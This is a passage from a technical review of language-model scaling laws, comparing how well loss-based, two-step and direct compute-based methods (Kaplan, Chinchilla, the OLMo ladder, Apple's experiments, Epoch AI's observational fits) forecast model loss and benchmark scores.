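| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The imitation starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then adjusted it for the effect of their batch size, the number of tokens per training step.)

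Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, out of their compute count. This understates compute by about 10% for the largest models in the series and about 90% for the smallest. Their warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which for some small models was longer than the ideal length of the whole run, so those models needed extra text to get past it. The batch was so large that small models took only a few hundred steps. Each of these faults either hurts small models most or makes their compute look too low, which changes the slope of the line that a forecaster extends to large models.

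Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, mostly with algebra. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, used it to generate losses for 20 hypothetical models in Kaplan's size range, and left out embedding parameters, as Kaplan had. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million total parameters but less than 5% of one with a billion, so omitting them bends the curve for small models. Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models of up to 4.6 million parameters. For these models, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

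Pearce and Song treat the counting as the main cause, but in the larger experiment it accounts for less than half of the drop from 0.85 to 0.5. The larger experiment is better evidence on this point, because Pearce and Song started from Kaplan's adjusted figure and didn't examine the warmup. Both studies found that decay has little effect on the division of compute.

Kaplan's mistake about model size had surprisingly little effect on the relation between compute and loss. Porian and colleagues found that the long warmup and large batch made losses too high, while the layer missing from the compute count made compute too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the curve from their reproduction of Kaplan's setup almost coincided with the curve from the fully tuned runs. Loss also changes slowly with model size near the optimum. By the formulas above, Gopher had four times as many parameters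 as it should have had, which raised its loss by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats.

Kaplan's formula for loss has another problem, which extrapolating much further would have exposed. It makes loss proportional to 1/C^0.057, with no floor. Pearce and Song used a formula with a floor to generate losses for imaginary models, then fitted a formula without one to those losses and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. The two curves look alike over Kaplan's range. But starting from a loss of 1.94, Kaplan's formula gives 1.70 after a tenfold increase in compute, which is about where Hoffmann and colleagues put the loss of a perfect predictor.

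### Why loss is regular, and when forecasts of it fail

Training directly reduces the quantity that a loss law describes, and averaging over millions of tokens removes most of the sampling noise. Many design details also have little effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed number of parameters, and loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. But 3% of a loss of 2 nats is 0.06 nats, about as much as ten times the compute would reduce Chinchilla's loss. Developers therefore need to keep the design consistent across model sizes to see the trend clearly.

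Theory gives some reason to expect the formula's general shape. Hoffmann and colleagues note that for two-layer networks the penalty for limited model size should shrink as 1/N^0.5, and that results on training algorithms suggest the penalty for limited data shrinks no faster than 1/D^0.5. The fitted exponents are well below 0.5, so researchers still have to measure them.

A fixed recipe can include settings that change with model size. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 nats but barely helped large ones. A series with badly tuned small models will therefore seem to improve faster than it should, and the forecast for a large model will be too optimistic. They used their small models to find how the best batch size and learning rate change with size. A formula with a loss floor extrapolated well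 for models trained with these settings, but poorly for the series without this tuning. As a test, they trained a 901-million-parameter model with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, three times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 was in line with the trend.

Learning-rate schedules matter much more for forecasting loss than for deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data. Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's division with a constant learning rate, but decaying the rate gave clearly lower losses, and the benefit persisted at larger scales. A law fitted to runs without decay will therefore overestimate the loss of a run with decay. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that performance is noticeably worse when the schedule is more than 25% longer than the run, so a developer can't simply take the loss of a short run from the middle of a long one. Training each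 length separately roughly doubled the compute that Porian and colleagues needed for a set of experiments.

Repeated text is a further difficulty, because the formula's D counts a repeated token the same as a new one. Hoffmann and colleagues kept their fitted runs below one pass through the data and left repetition to later work. The full Chinchilla run made 1.24 passes through its largest source, their own web collection. Some repetition seems to be harmless. Kaplan and colleagues made about six passes through the training text in their full-length runs and saw no overfitting (learning the training text at the expense of new text), except possibly in the largest models. When they reduced the amount of text, larger models did overfit. The team estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid a penalty.

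Repetition may also explain a disagreement about OpenWebText2. Researchers at DeepSeek found that the best model size grew as C^0.578 on this dataset, faster than on their main one, and attributed the difference to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of 0.52 on the same dataset. They suspect, but did not test, that DeepSeek had to repeat text because its budgets were larger.

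A close fit doesn't guarantee a good long-range forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the curve of lowest loss against compute bends, so lines fitted to their smallest, middle and largest runs lead to different predictions. *Skaling* (2026) compares their formula, known as the Chinchilla formula, with one that combines the effects of parameters and data in a single term, as Kaplan's did. On one collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation, but its error was about three times as large for the runs farthest outside the fitted range as for runs inside it. The combined formula did only slightly better on those distant runs. When both formulas were fitted only to an L-shaped selection of runs, however, the combined formula's error on the distant runs was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's.

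### Changing the training data

A scaling law that works well for one training recipe can be badly wrong for another. The 901-million-parameter model that matched its own series' trend was trained on about 15 billion tokens and had a measured loss of 2.94 nats. For that model size and amount of text, the Chinchilla formula predicts 2.64 nats with the published constants and 2.58 with the refitted ones. An error of at least 0.3 nats is several times the reduction in loss that Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute. The two projects used different text, tokenizers and learning-rate schedules.

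Brandfonbrener and colleagues changed only the data, training 88 models on each of six datasets, including ordinary web pages, mathematical text and pure computer code. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and used up to 4.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The losses of paired models followed the relation L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁, where L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the first and second datasets, and E₀ and E₁ are the floors of those losses. If κ is 1 and K is 0.55, for example, a model 0.40 nats above the floor on the first dataset has a partner 0.22 nats above the floor on the second. Although the fitted values of κ were close to 1, ranging from 0.88 to 1.13, treating the relation as a straight line made extrapolations substantially worse.

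The curves still predicted the losses well for 3.3-billion-parameter models trained on each dataset with 10²¹ FLOP, about 20 times the largest budget in the fit. A developer who already has a law for one dataset can therefore get one for another with few new training runs. With as few as eight models trained on the new data, translating the old law gave substantially better predictions than fitting a new law from scratch.

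The relation also implies that the best model size for a given compute budget is the same on every dataset it connects. This roughly held for the six datasets. It also agrees with the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues got when they repeated their fixed-budget method, which were 0.50 on a public web collection and 0.53 on code. But the Chinchilla formula can't hold on two connected datasets unless κ is exactly 1, because raising a sum of two penalties to any other power doesn't give a sum of the same form. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used L = E + ((A/N)^(a/b) + B/D)^b instead, and regard the correct formula as an open question. Research groups agree that loss falls as a power law towards a floor, but not on how the effects of parameters and data combine.

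Loss depends on the text used for measurement as well as the text used for training. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as web pages, and found that the losses differed from the loss on web text by a roughly constant amount. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a wider range of text and found larger departures from this pattern. For models trained on web text with little code, each further reduction in loss on web text brought a smaller improvement on code. They predicted that even models with the lowest achievable loss on their own training data would often have a much higher loss on another dataset than models trained on that dataset. This was true even for two similar general mixtures.

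In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) investigated which design choices change these relations between losses. They found that the pretraining data determined the trend. Model size, optimizer settings and the tokenizer generally had limited effects, and so did replacing the usual transformer architecture with Mamba, a very different design that processes text through a running internal state. Architecture can still affect the loss a developer gets for its compute, because a better architecture can lower the losses on two texts together, which moves a model along the curve without changing the curve. Because the curve depends on the data, outsiders can reliably predict a company's loss on one text from its loss on another only if they can compare its model with others trained on similar data.

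## Controlled training runs that forecast benchmark scores

Developers can also use a series of small models to forecast a benchmark score. They can forecast the score directly from compute, or in two steps, by forecasting a loss from compute and then converting that loss into a score. Companies have tried both methods on their largest models, and researchers with smaller budgets have since tested both in public.

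### Forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts of GPT-4's performance. To predict the model's loss, OpenAI fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss floor, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It says the prediction was highly accurate but gives no numerical error.

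The other forecast was for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. Here the small models had up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI estimated each model's pass rate on each problem (the share of attempts that produce a working program) and found approximately that

−(average of the log pass rate over the problems) = α / C^k

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose k is 0.3, so that each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side. If it starts at 2.0, it falls to 1.0, then 0.5, then 0.25. The typical pass rate, in the sense of the geometric mean, rises from 14% to 37%, 61% and 78%. Those gains are uneven, but the quantity that OpenAI extrapolated follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

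*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a very similar formula from the scaling law for loss. The derivation assumes that the loss on every token of a correct answer shrinks as the same power of model size and has no floor, so the total loss on the answer shrinks as that power too. The negative logarithm of the chance of writing the whole answer equals this total, so it also follows a power law. The assumption of no floor is doubtful for a single attempt. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) includes a floor in the formula and counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The fitted floor shrinks as the number of attempts grows and is effectively zero by about 100 attempts.

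OpenAI's formula forecasts the average log pass rate, not the plain average of the pass rates that people usually quote. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same average log pass rate as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but the first model's average pass rate is 50% and the second's is 30%. To get the ordinary score, a forecaster also needs to know how pass rates vary between problems.

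The formula also fails for any problem that a small model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and wrote that the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, which makes them a stricter test than forecasts made after the result is known. But they don't cover the problems far beyond the small models, which are the ones a safety team would most want to know about.

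OpenAI also reported a task where extrapolation would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Outsiders can't repeat either forecast because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method. Its plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

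Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a two-step forecast of the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. According to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Meta first searched for the best model size at each of several small compute budgets. It then fitted a curve relating these models' compute to their loss on the correct answers, adjusted for answer length, and an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy.

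The ARC-Challenge score was fairly easy to forecast for a model of this size. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% after post-training, and near the top of an S-curve even a large error in predicted loss hardly changes the predicted score. A close forecast on ARC-Challenge would therefore be weak evidence that the method works for a benchmark like GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which the same model scored 51.1%.

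Meta also used small-model forecasts to choose its data mixture. It trained several small models on a candidate mixture, predicted how a large model would perform with it, and repeated this for other mixtures. The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Because Meta released the weights, anyone can measure the model's loss on any text. But they can't train a new series of small models on the same data, because Meta published the proportions and cleaning methods but not the text.

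### The OLMo model ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-step method on OLMo 2, a fully open model family. Their two target models were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They trained 16 smaller models for the ladder, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and, for each size, four amounts of text from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3.2% of the compute used for the 7B model and 1.3% of the compute used for the 13B model. Its largest single run used about 1/80 of the 7B model's compute and 1/200 of the 13B model's.

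For each benchmark, they measured the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte and fitted the usual formula to it, with separate terms for parameters and tokens. They then fitted an S-curve relating this loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). They added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the top of the curve realistic.

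For MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, the two fitted formulas are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For the 13B model, the penalties are about 0.18 for parameters and 0.09 for tokens, so the forecast loss is 0.72 bits per byte and the forecast accuracy is 54%. The model scored about 51.5%. Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was off by only 0.3 points. Rounding the published constants to two decimal places is enough to explain the difference between the two forecasts.

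The table gives the errors for all eight benchmarks in percentage points of accuracy. The last two columns come from a variant that uses the loss on web text (the public C4 collection) instead of the loss on the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, answer loss | 13B, answer loss | 7B, web-text loss | 13B, web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
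| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Forecasts based on the loss on the answers had an average error of 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The forecasts for four benchmarks were within about 2 points, but those for the two ARC tests were poor. A small number of questions can't explain the poor forecasts, because the standard error on ARC-Challenge is about 1.4 points and the forecast for the 13B model missed by 11.

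Most of the error on ARC-Challenge came from the loss forecast. The fitted formula has a floor of 0.65 and a parameter penalty of 702,975/N^0.79, which is only 0.007 for the 13B model, so it implies that a larger model would barely lower the loss. The formula predicted a loss of about 0.77 bits per byte, but the true loss was about 0.70. The parameter exponent was 0.79 on ARC-Challenge and 0.20 on HellaSwag, which suggests that four model sizes were too few to estimate it reliably. For the 7B model, the forecast loss was 7.0% too high. The S-curve missed the accuracy by 7.6% when given the true loss and by 16.9% when given the forecast loss.

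Web-text loss gave better forecasts on average, with errors of 2.0 points for the 7B model and 3.5 for the 13B. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the loss on the answers, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the benchmarks with the most questions, and because web text may be a poor guide to benchmarks in other fields. They compared these options on the same two models, so the best option for each benchmark might differ for another model.

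Their forecasts of web-text loss weren't especially accurate either, at 2.0% too low for the 7B model and 3.8% too low for the 13B. By the published Chinchilla formula, a 4% reduction in loss takes about ten times the compute. The two target models also had different training recipes. The ladder's learning rates followed the 7B model's settings, but the 13B model's peak learning rate was three times as high.

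Schaeffer and colleagues traced much of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A natural remedy is to include those options in the loss, which Bhagia and colleagues tried. When they predicted accuracy from the true value of this new measure, the average error fell from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the measure was harder to use in a complete forecast, where its value must also be predicted, and the errors on MMLU rose to 9.0 and 10.4 points. This happened because its values fall in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, the value is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. An error of 0.6% in forecasting the measure led to an error of 2.9% in accuracy.

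Bhagia and colleagues propose identifying hard-to-forecast benchmarks in advance by measuring how much the loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, including two they had dropped from the main test as too noisy, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7B model. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.33.

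All these results come from comparing the full text of the answers. When models had to choose an answer letter instead, the ladder models were too small to do better than guessing. The target models' scores in the letter format stayed at chance until about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B, then rose sharply. For each model, the jump came at nearly the same step on every benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast final MMLU scores in this format to within 0.4 points, but only with checkpoints from after the jump, which meant waiting until the 7B run was about half finished and the 13B run about a quarter finished.

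They later used the same ladder to predict scores for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 200 times the compute of the whole ladder. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Shrinking the ladder increased the errors more. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% to about 12%. For a fixed budget, adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

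The targets were OLMo 2 models from before the last stage of pretraining, in which developers lower the learning rate and switch to selected high-quality text. That stage can change scores more at some model sizes than at others. When Meta added practice questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, at this stage, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by 24.0% on held-out GSM8K problems, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. A ladder of small models would therefore have overstated the benefit for the large one.

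### Averages over many benchmarks

Errors on single benchmarks partly cancel in an average. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. They forecast the average share of wrong answers over 17 benchmarks with the formula

Err = ε − k × exp(−γL)

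where L is the loss on C4 and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As loss falls, the exponential grows and the error rate drops below its upper limit ε.

The results below are for the study's largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. Each figure is the prediction error as a percentage of the model's actual error rate, so if a model gets 30% of questions wrong, an 80% prediction error is 24 percentage points.

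| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

An error as small as 0.05% must be partly luck. If each of the 17 benchmarks had 1,000 questions and scores near 50%, the average would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, whereas 0.05% of a 50% error rate is 0.025 points. The forecast also depended heavily on one model with 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues removed it from the fit between loss and error rate, the forecast's error on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

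Forecasting loss took less compute. The researchers could predict the loss of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7% from models that used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, but they used 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict its average error rate. They had also trained 435 small models to search for good settings and chosen four sizes that closely followed the overall trend.

Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 benchmarks from 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by 10 points. They wanted to measure real differences between models rather than noise. A developer can make the same selection before a large run because it requires only small models. But the resulting average leaves out abilities that small models lack.

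Lourie and colleagues reexamined all 46 benchmarks and counted 18 (39%) as predictable, because scores on them lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much from model to model, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply. The 39% includes only benchmarks that one simple type of formula describes well, so other formulas might work on some of the rest. For example, the scores that stayed flat and then climbed steeply may follow an S-curve like those in the OLMo ladder.

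Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text (the text on which researchers measure loss) can reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on C4. When they compared the same models and CoQA scores using loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed better. A likely reason is that C4 is mostly English prose and RedPajama also contains code, so a C4 model needs to be much stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code. A developer who picks the training data that gives the highest score at a given loss could therefore choose either dataset, depending on the validation text.

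Small differences in testing matter too. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten benchmarks used both by Gadre and colleagues and in DataDecide, another set of open training runs. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre's runs but improved steadily in DataDecide's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in DataDecide's runs because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Social IQa had an incorrect answer key in one version of the testing software, so Lourie and colleagues left it out. Mistakes like this may explain some apparent failures of scaling.

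### Direct forecasts from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good. They carried out 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the accuracy on a benchmark. This closely resembles OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, except that Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average score and OpenAI averaged the logarithms for separate problems. Their version therefore predicts the ordinary score.

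For multiple-choice tests, they rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero: Q = (accuracy − guessing) / (1 − guessing). If a model scores 62.5% on a four-option test, Q is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.5, and −ln Q is 0.69. With an invented α of 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q to 0.35, which makes Q 0.71 and the forecast accuracy 78%. They estimated the guessing level from ten tiny models, because models that guess don't always score exactly 25%.

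The formula applies under fairly narrow conditions. Every model in the main fit was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with the same data mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and left out any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. They then forecast scores for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

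Across twelve benchmarks, the simple power law had an average error of 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K. On LBPP, a harder programming benchmark, the models scored so low that an error of 1.5 points was 13% of their scores. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the evidence favoring the simple power law is weak.

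Krajewski and colleagues also extended the formula to other ratios of tokens to parameters by giving parameters (N) and tokens (D) separate penalties: −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β. The average error was 1.8 points on runs held back from the fit because they used more compute or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiments. Another version, for HumanEval with repeated attempts, had an error of 2.8 points.

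In a separate comparison with two-step forecasts, they fitted every method to the same runs and tested it on the same larger ones. (The averages for the direct formulas differ from those above, so only the figures within this table are comparable.)

| Method | Average error in points | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, curve with a bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
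| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-step, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

The two-step errors are about three times as large as those of the direct power law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding, in which the conversion to accuracy amplifies any error in the forecast loss. This can happen, as it did with ARC-Challenge in the OLMo ladder. But compounding doesn't explain all the error in the OLMo ladder, where forecasts that started from the true loss still had an average relative error of 3.7% for the 7B model and 3.5% for the 13B, more than half the error of the complete forecasts.

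The number of constants probably matters too. The direct power law has two, and it assumes that accuracy starts at the level of random guessing and ends at 100%. The S-curve from loss to accuracy has four, including two that set the bottom and top of the curve, and forecasting the loss requires more. The top is one of the hardest constants to estimate from small models, and fixing it at 100% avoids having to do so. But the formula will then be too optimistic for benchmarks with ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower maximum for these.

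They also write that two-step formulas often fit the small runs better and fail only when extrapolated. This is true of the ARC-Challenge example but not of their averages, where the two-step S-curve explained 97.4% of the variation in the fitted runs and the direct power law explained 98.6%. Some of the direct method's advantage may therefore come from a better-chosen curve, which a two-step forecast could also use.

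Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a direct forecast, with the opposite result. They merged their two formulas into one that predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens, and the average error exceeded 30 points for both target models. The merged formula did worse than the two-step forecast on only four of the eight benchmarks, so a few very bad fits must account for much of that average. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the fitted formula predicted no benefit from larger models. The merged formula had seven constants, and they could fit it only to the 16 finished ladder models, because the intermediate checkpoints that had helped fit the S-curve could not be used. Fitting a direct formula with two constants to dozens of runs is much easier.

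### Whether these results conflict

The OLMo ladder and the Apple experiments have four benchmarks in common. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | OLMo ladder, 7B | OLMo ladder, 13B | Apple, direct power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The direct forecast did far better on the ARC tests and slightly worse on the other two. But the OLMo targets had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, whereas the Apple targets had at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Errors usually grow as forecasts extrapolate further, so the table doesn't show which method would be more accurate over the same range. The Apple results do show that ARC-Challenge can be forecast well, so the OLMo ladder's poor forecast doesn't mean the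 test is inherently unpredictable.

Gadre and colleagues' predictions of error rate on HellaSwag were off by up to 82%, while the other two groups predicted accuracy to within about 3 points. Gadre and colleagues fitted one exponential curve to a handful of models, some with only 11 million parameters. According to Krajewski and colleagues, HellaSwag scores improve at an increasing rate at low compute and at a decreasing rate at high compute. An exponential curve in loss can't easily fit both trends, so the large errors may be due more to the formula than to the benchmark.

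*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, the reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, found that fewer than half of benchmarks are predictable, while the Apple paper by Krajewski and colleagues forecast twelve out of twelve with modest errors. These findings are compatible because the two studies tested different relations on different data. Lourie and colleagues examined whether scores had a simple relation to loss on 46 benchmarks, including many that small models could barely do. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and removed runs that scored close to guessing before testing for a simple relation between scores and compute. Their filter removes the flat beginning of the curve, which accounts for some of the irregular cases in the reanalysis.

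The filter is fair because a developer can apply it before the large run, but it limits what the forecast can cover. Krajewski and colleagues report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by benchmark, and that fits below it can be unstable. Their method gives no forecast for an ability that no small model has yet shown, so it does not solve the main problem with emergent abilities.

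The data mixture also affects which benchmarks pass the filter. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 instead of their own mixture, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. GSM8K was forecastable in the main experiment at least partly because a tenth of the training text was mathematical reasoning. An outsider who doesn't know a developer's mixture can't tell whether a benchmark has crossed its threshold in that developer's small models, or whether the developer has increased the share of relevant text between model generations.

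The two papers disagree mainly about how common predictable benchmarks are, and neither settles the question. Lourie and colleagues didn't try the direct formula, and Krajewski and colleagues didn't test a broad or random sample of benchmarks. The Apple results and the scores that Gadre and colleagues collected are public, so researchers could fit the direct formula to all 46 benchmarks and count how many it forecasts once small models score clearly above chance. Until someone does, the twelve successes on well-known benchmarks are good evidence that such forecasts can work within one training recipe over a short extrapolation, but weak evidence about a benchmark picked at random.

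### Signals richer than average loss

Some recent methods keep the intermediate step but replace average loss with more detailed information. For example, Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on individual token probabilities, and it outperformed a version given only averages in a like-for-like comparison.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) takes a simpler approach by looking for measurements that track accuracy better than loss does. One of its proxies is top-three accuracy, which is how often the right token is among the model's three most probable ones. It can improve while the model's first choice is still wrong, so it may show a trend before the benchmark score does. One test uses checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, which is about 18 times the compute.

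Unlike a ladder, these forecasts need part of the large run itself, about 6% of it in the 80,000-step test, so they can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start it. Because the early checkpoints come from the same model they forecast, they avoid errors caused by differences between small and large models, such as the change in learning rate between the OLMo targets.

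The published errors of the two methods aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues report average absolute error, whereas the proxy-metrics test uses root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. If a method misses one benchmark by 1 point and another by 7, its average absolute error is 4 points but its root-mean-square error is 5. The errors for the OLMo ladder and the Apple models are also average absolute errors, but they cover far fewer benchmarks and include the error from forecasting across model sizes. Ranking the methods would require testing them on the same runs, benchmarks and target models, as Krajewski and colleagues did for direct and two-step forecasts.

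## Statistical fits across models from many laboratories

A series of training runs costs more than most researchers can afford, and it describes only one training recipe. A cheaper method is to collect published models, estimate how much compute each one took to train, look up or measure their benchmark scores, and fit a curve. This is an observational study. The researchers don't control how each model was trained or on what data mixture, so either may vary along with compute.

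### Loss calculated from model size and data

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It uses the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench, including BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-Bench tasks.

Owen calculated each model's loss, rather than measuring it, by applying a published scaling law to the number of parameters N and training tokens D. He then converted the loss to "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with the best split between N and D. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so its training compute, 6ND, is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the published Chinchilla constants, its calculated loss is 1.95 nats. A model with 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens would reach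 that loss with 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Llama 3 8B's scaled compute is half the compute Meta used. The conversion puts small models with long training runs on the same axis as larger models with shorter ones.

The next step is to fit an S-curve relating score to scaled compute. To test this, Owen fitted the curve to the models with less scaled compute and predicted the scores of the rest. For aggregate scores, predictions one order of magnitude of scaled compute ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. The method also needed some models that had already begun to improve. Krajewski and colleagues' direct forecasts were more accurate, but they covered a single training recipe and extrapolated less far.

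Single tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had far larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. The predictions were still significantly better than chance and than a baseline that used each task's average score. Extrapolating the aggregate curve, Owen estimated that models would pass the human level on BIG-Bench, taken as 80%, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

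The loss calculation assumes that every laboratory's models follow one law, so two models with the same N and D get the same loss, whatever text they were trained on. Controlled runs have shown how wrong this can be, and published models show it too. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists the size, training data and scores of dozens of base models. The table below shows six that used similar amounts of compute, with losses calculated from the published Chinchilla constants. OPT and Llama come from Meta, Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba, and Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

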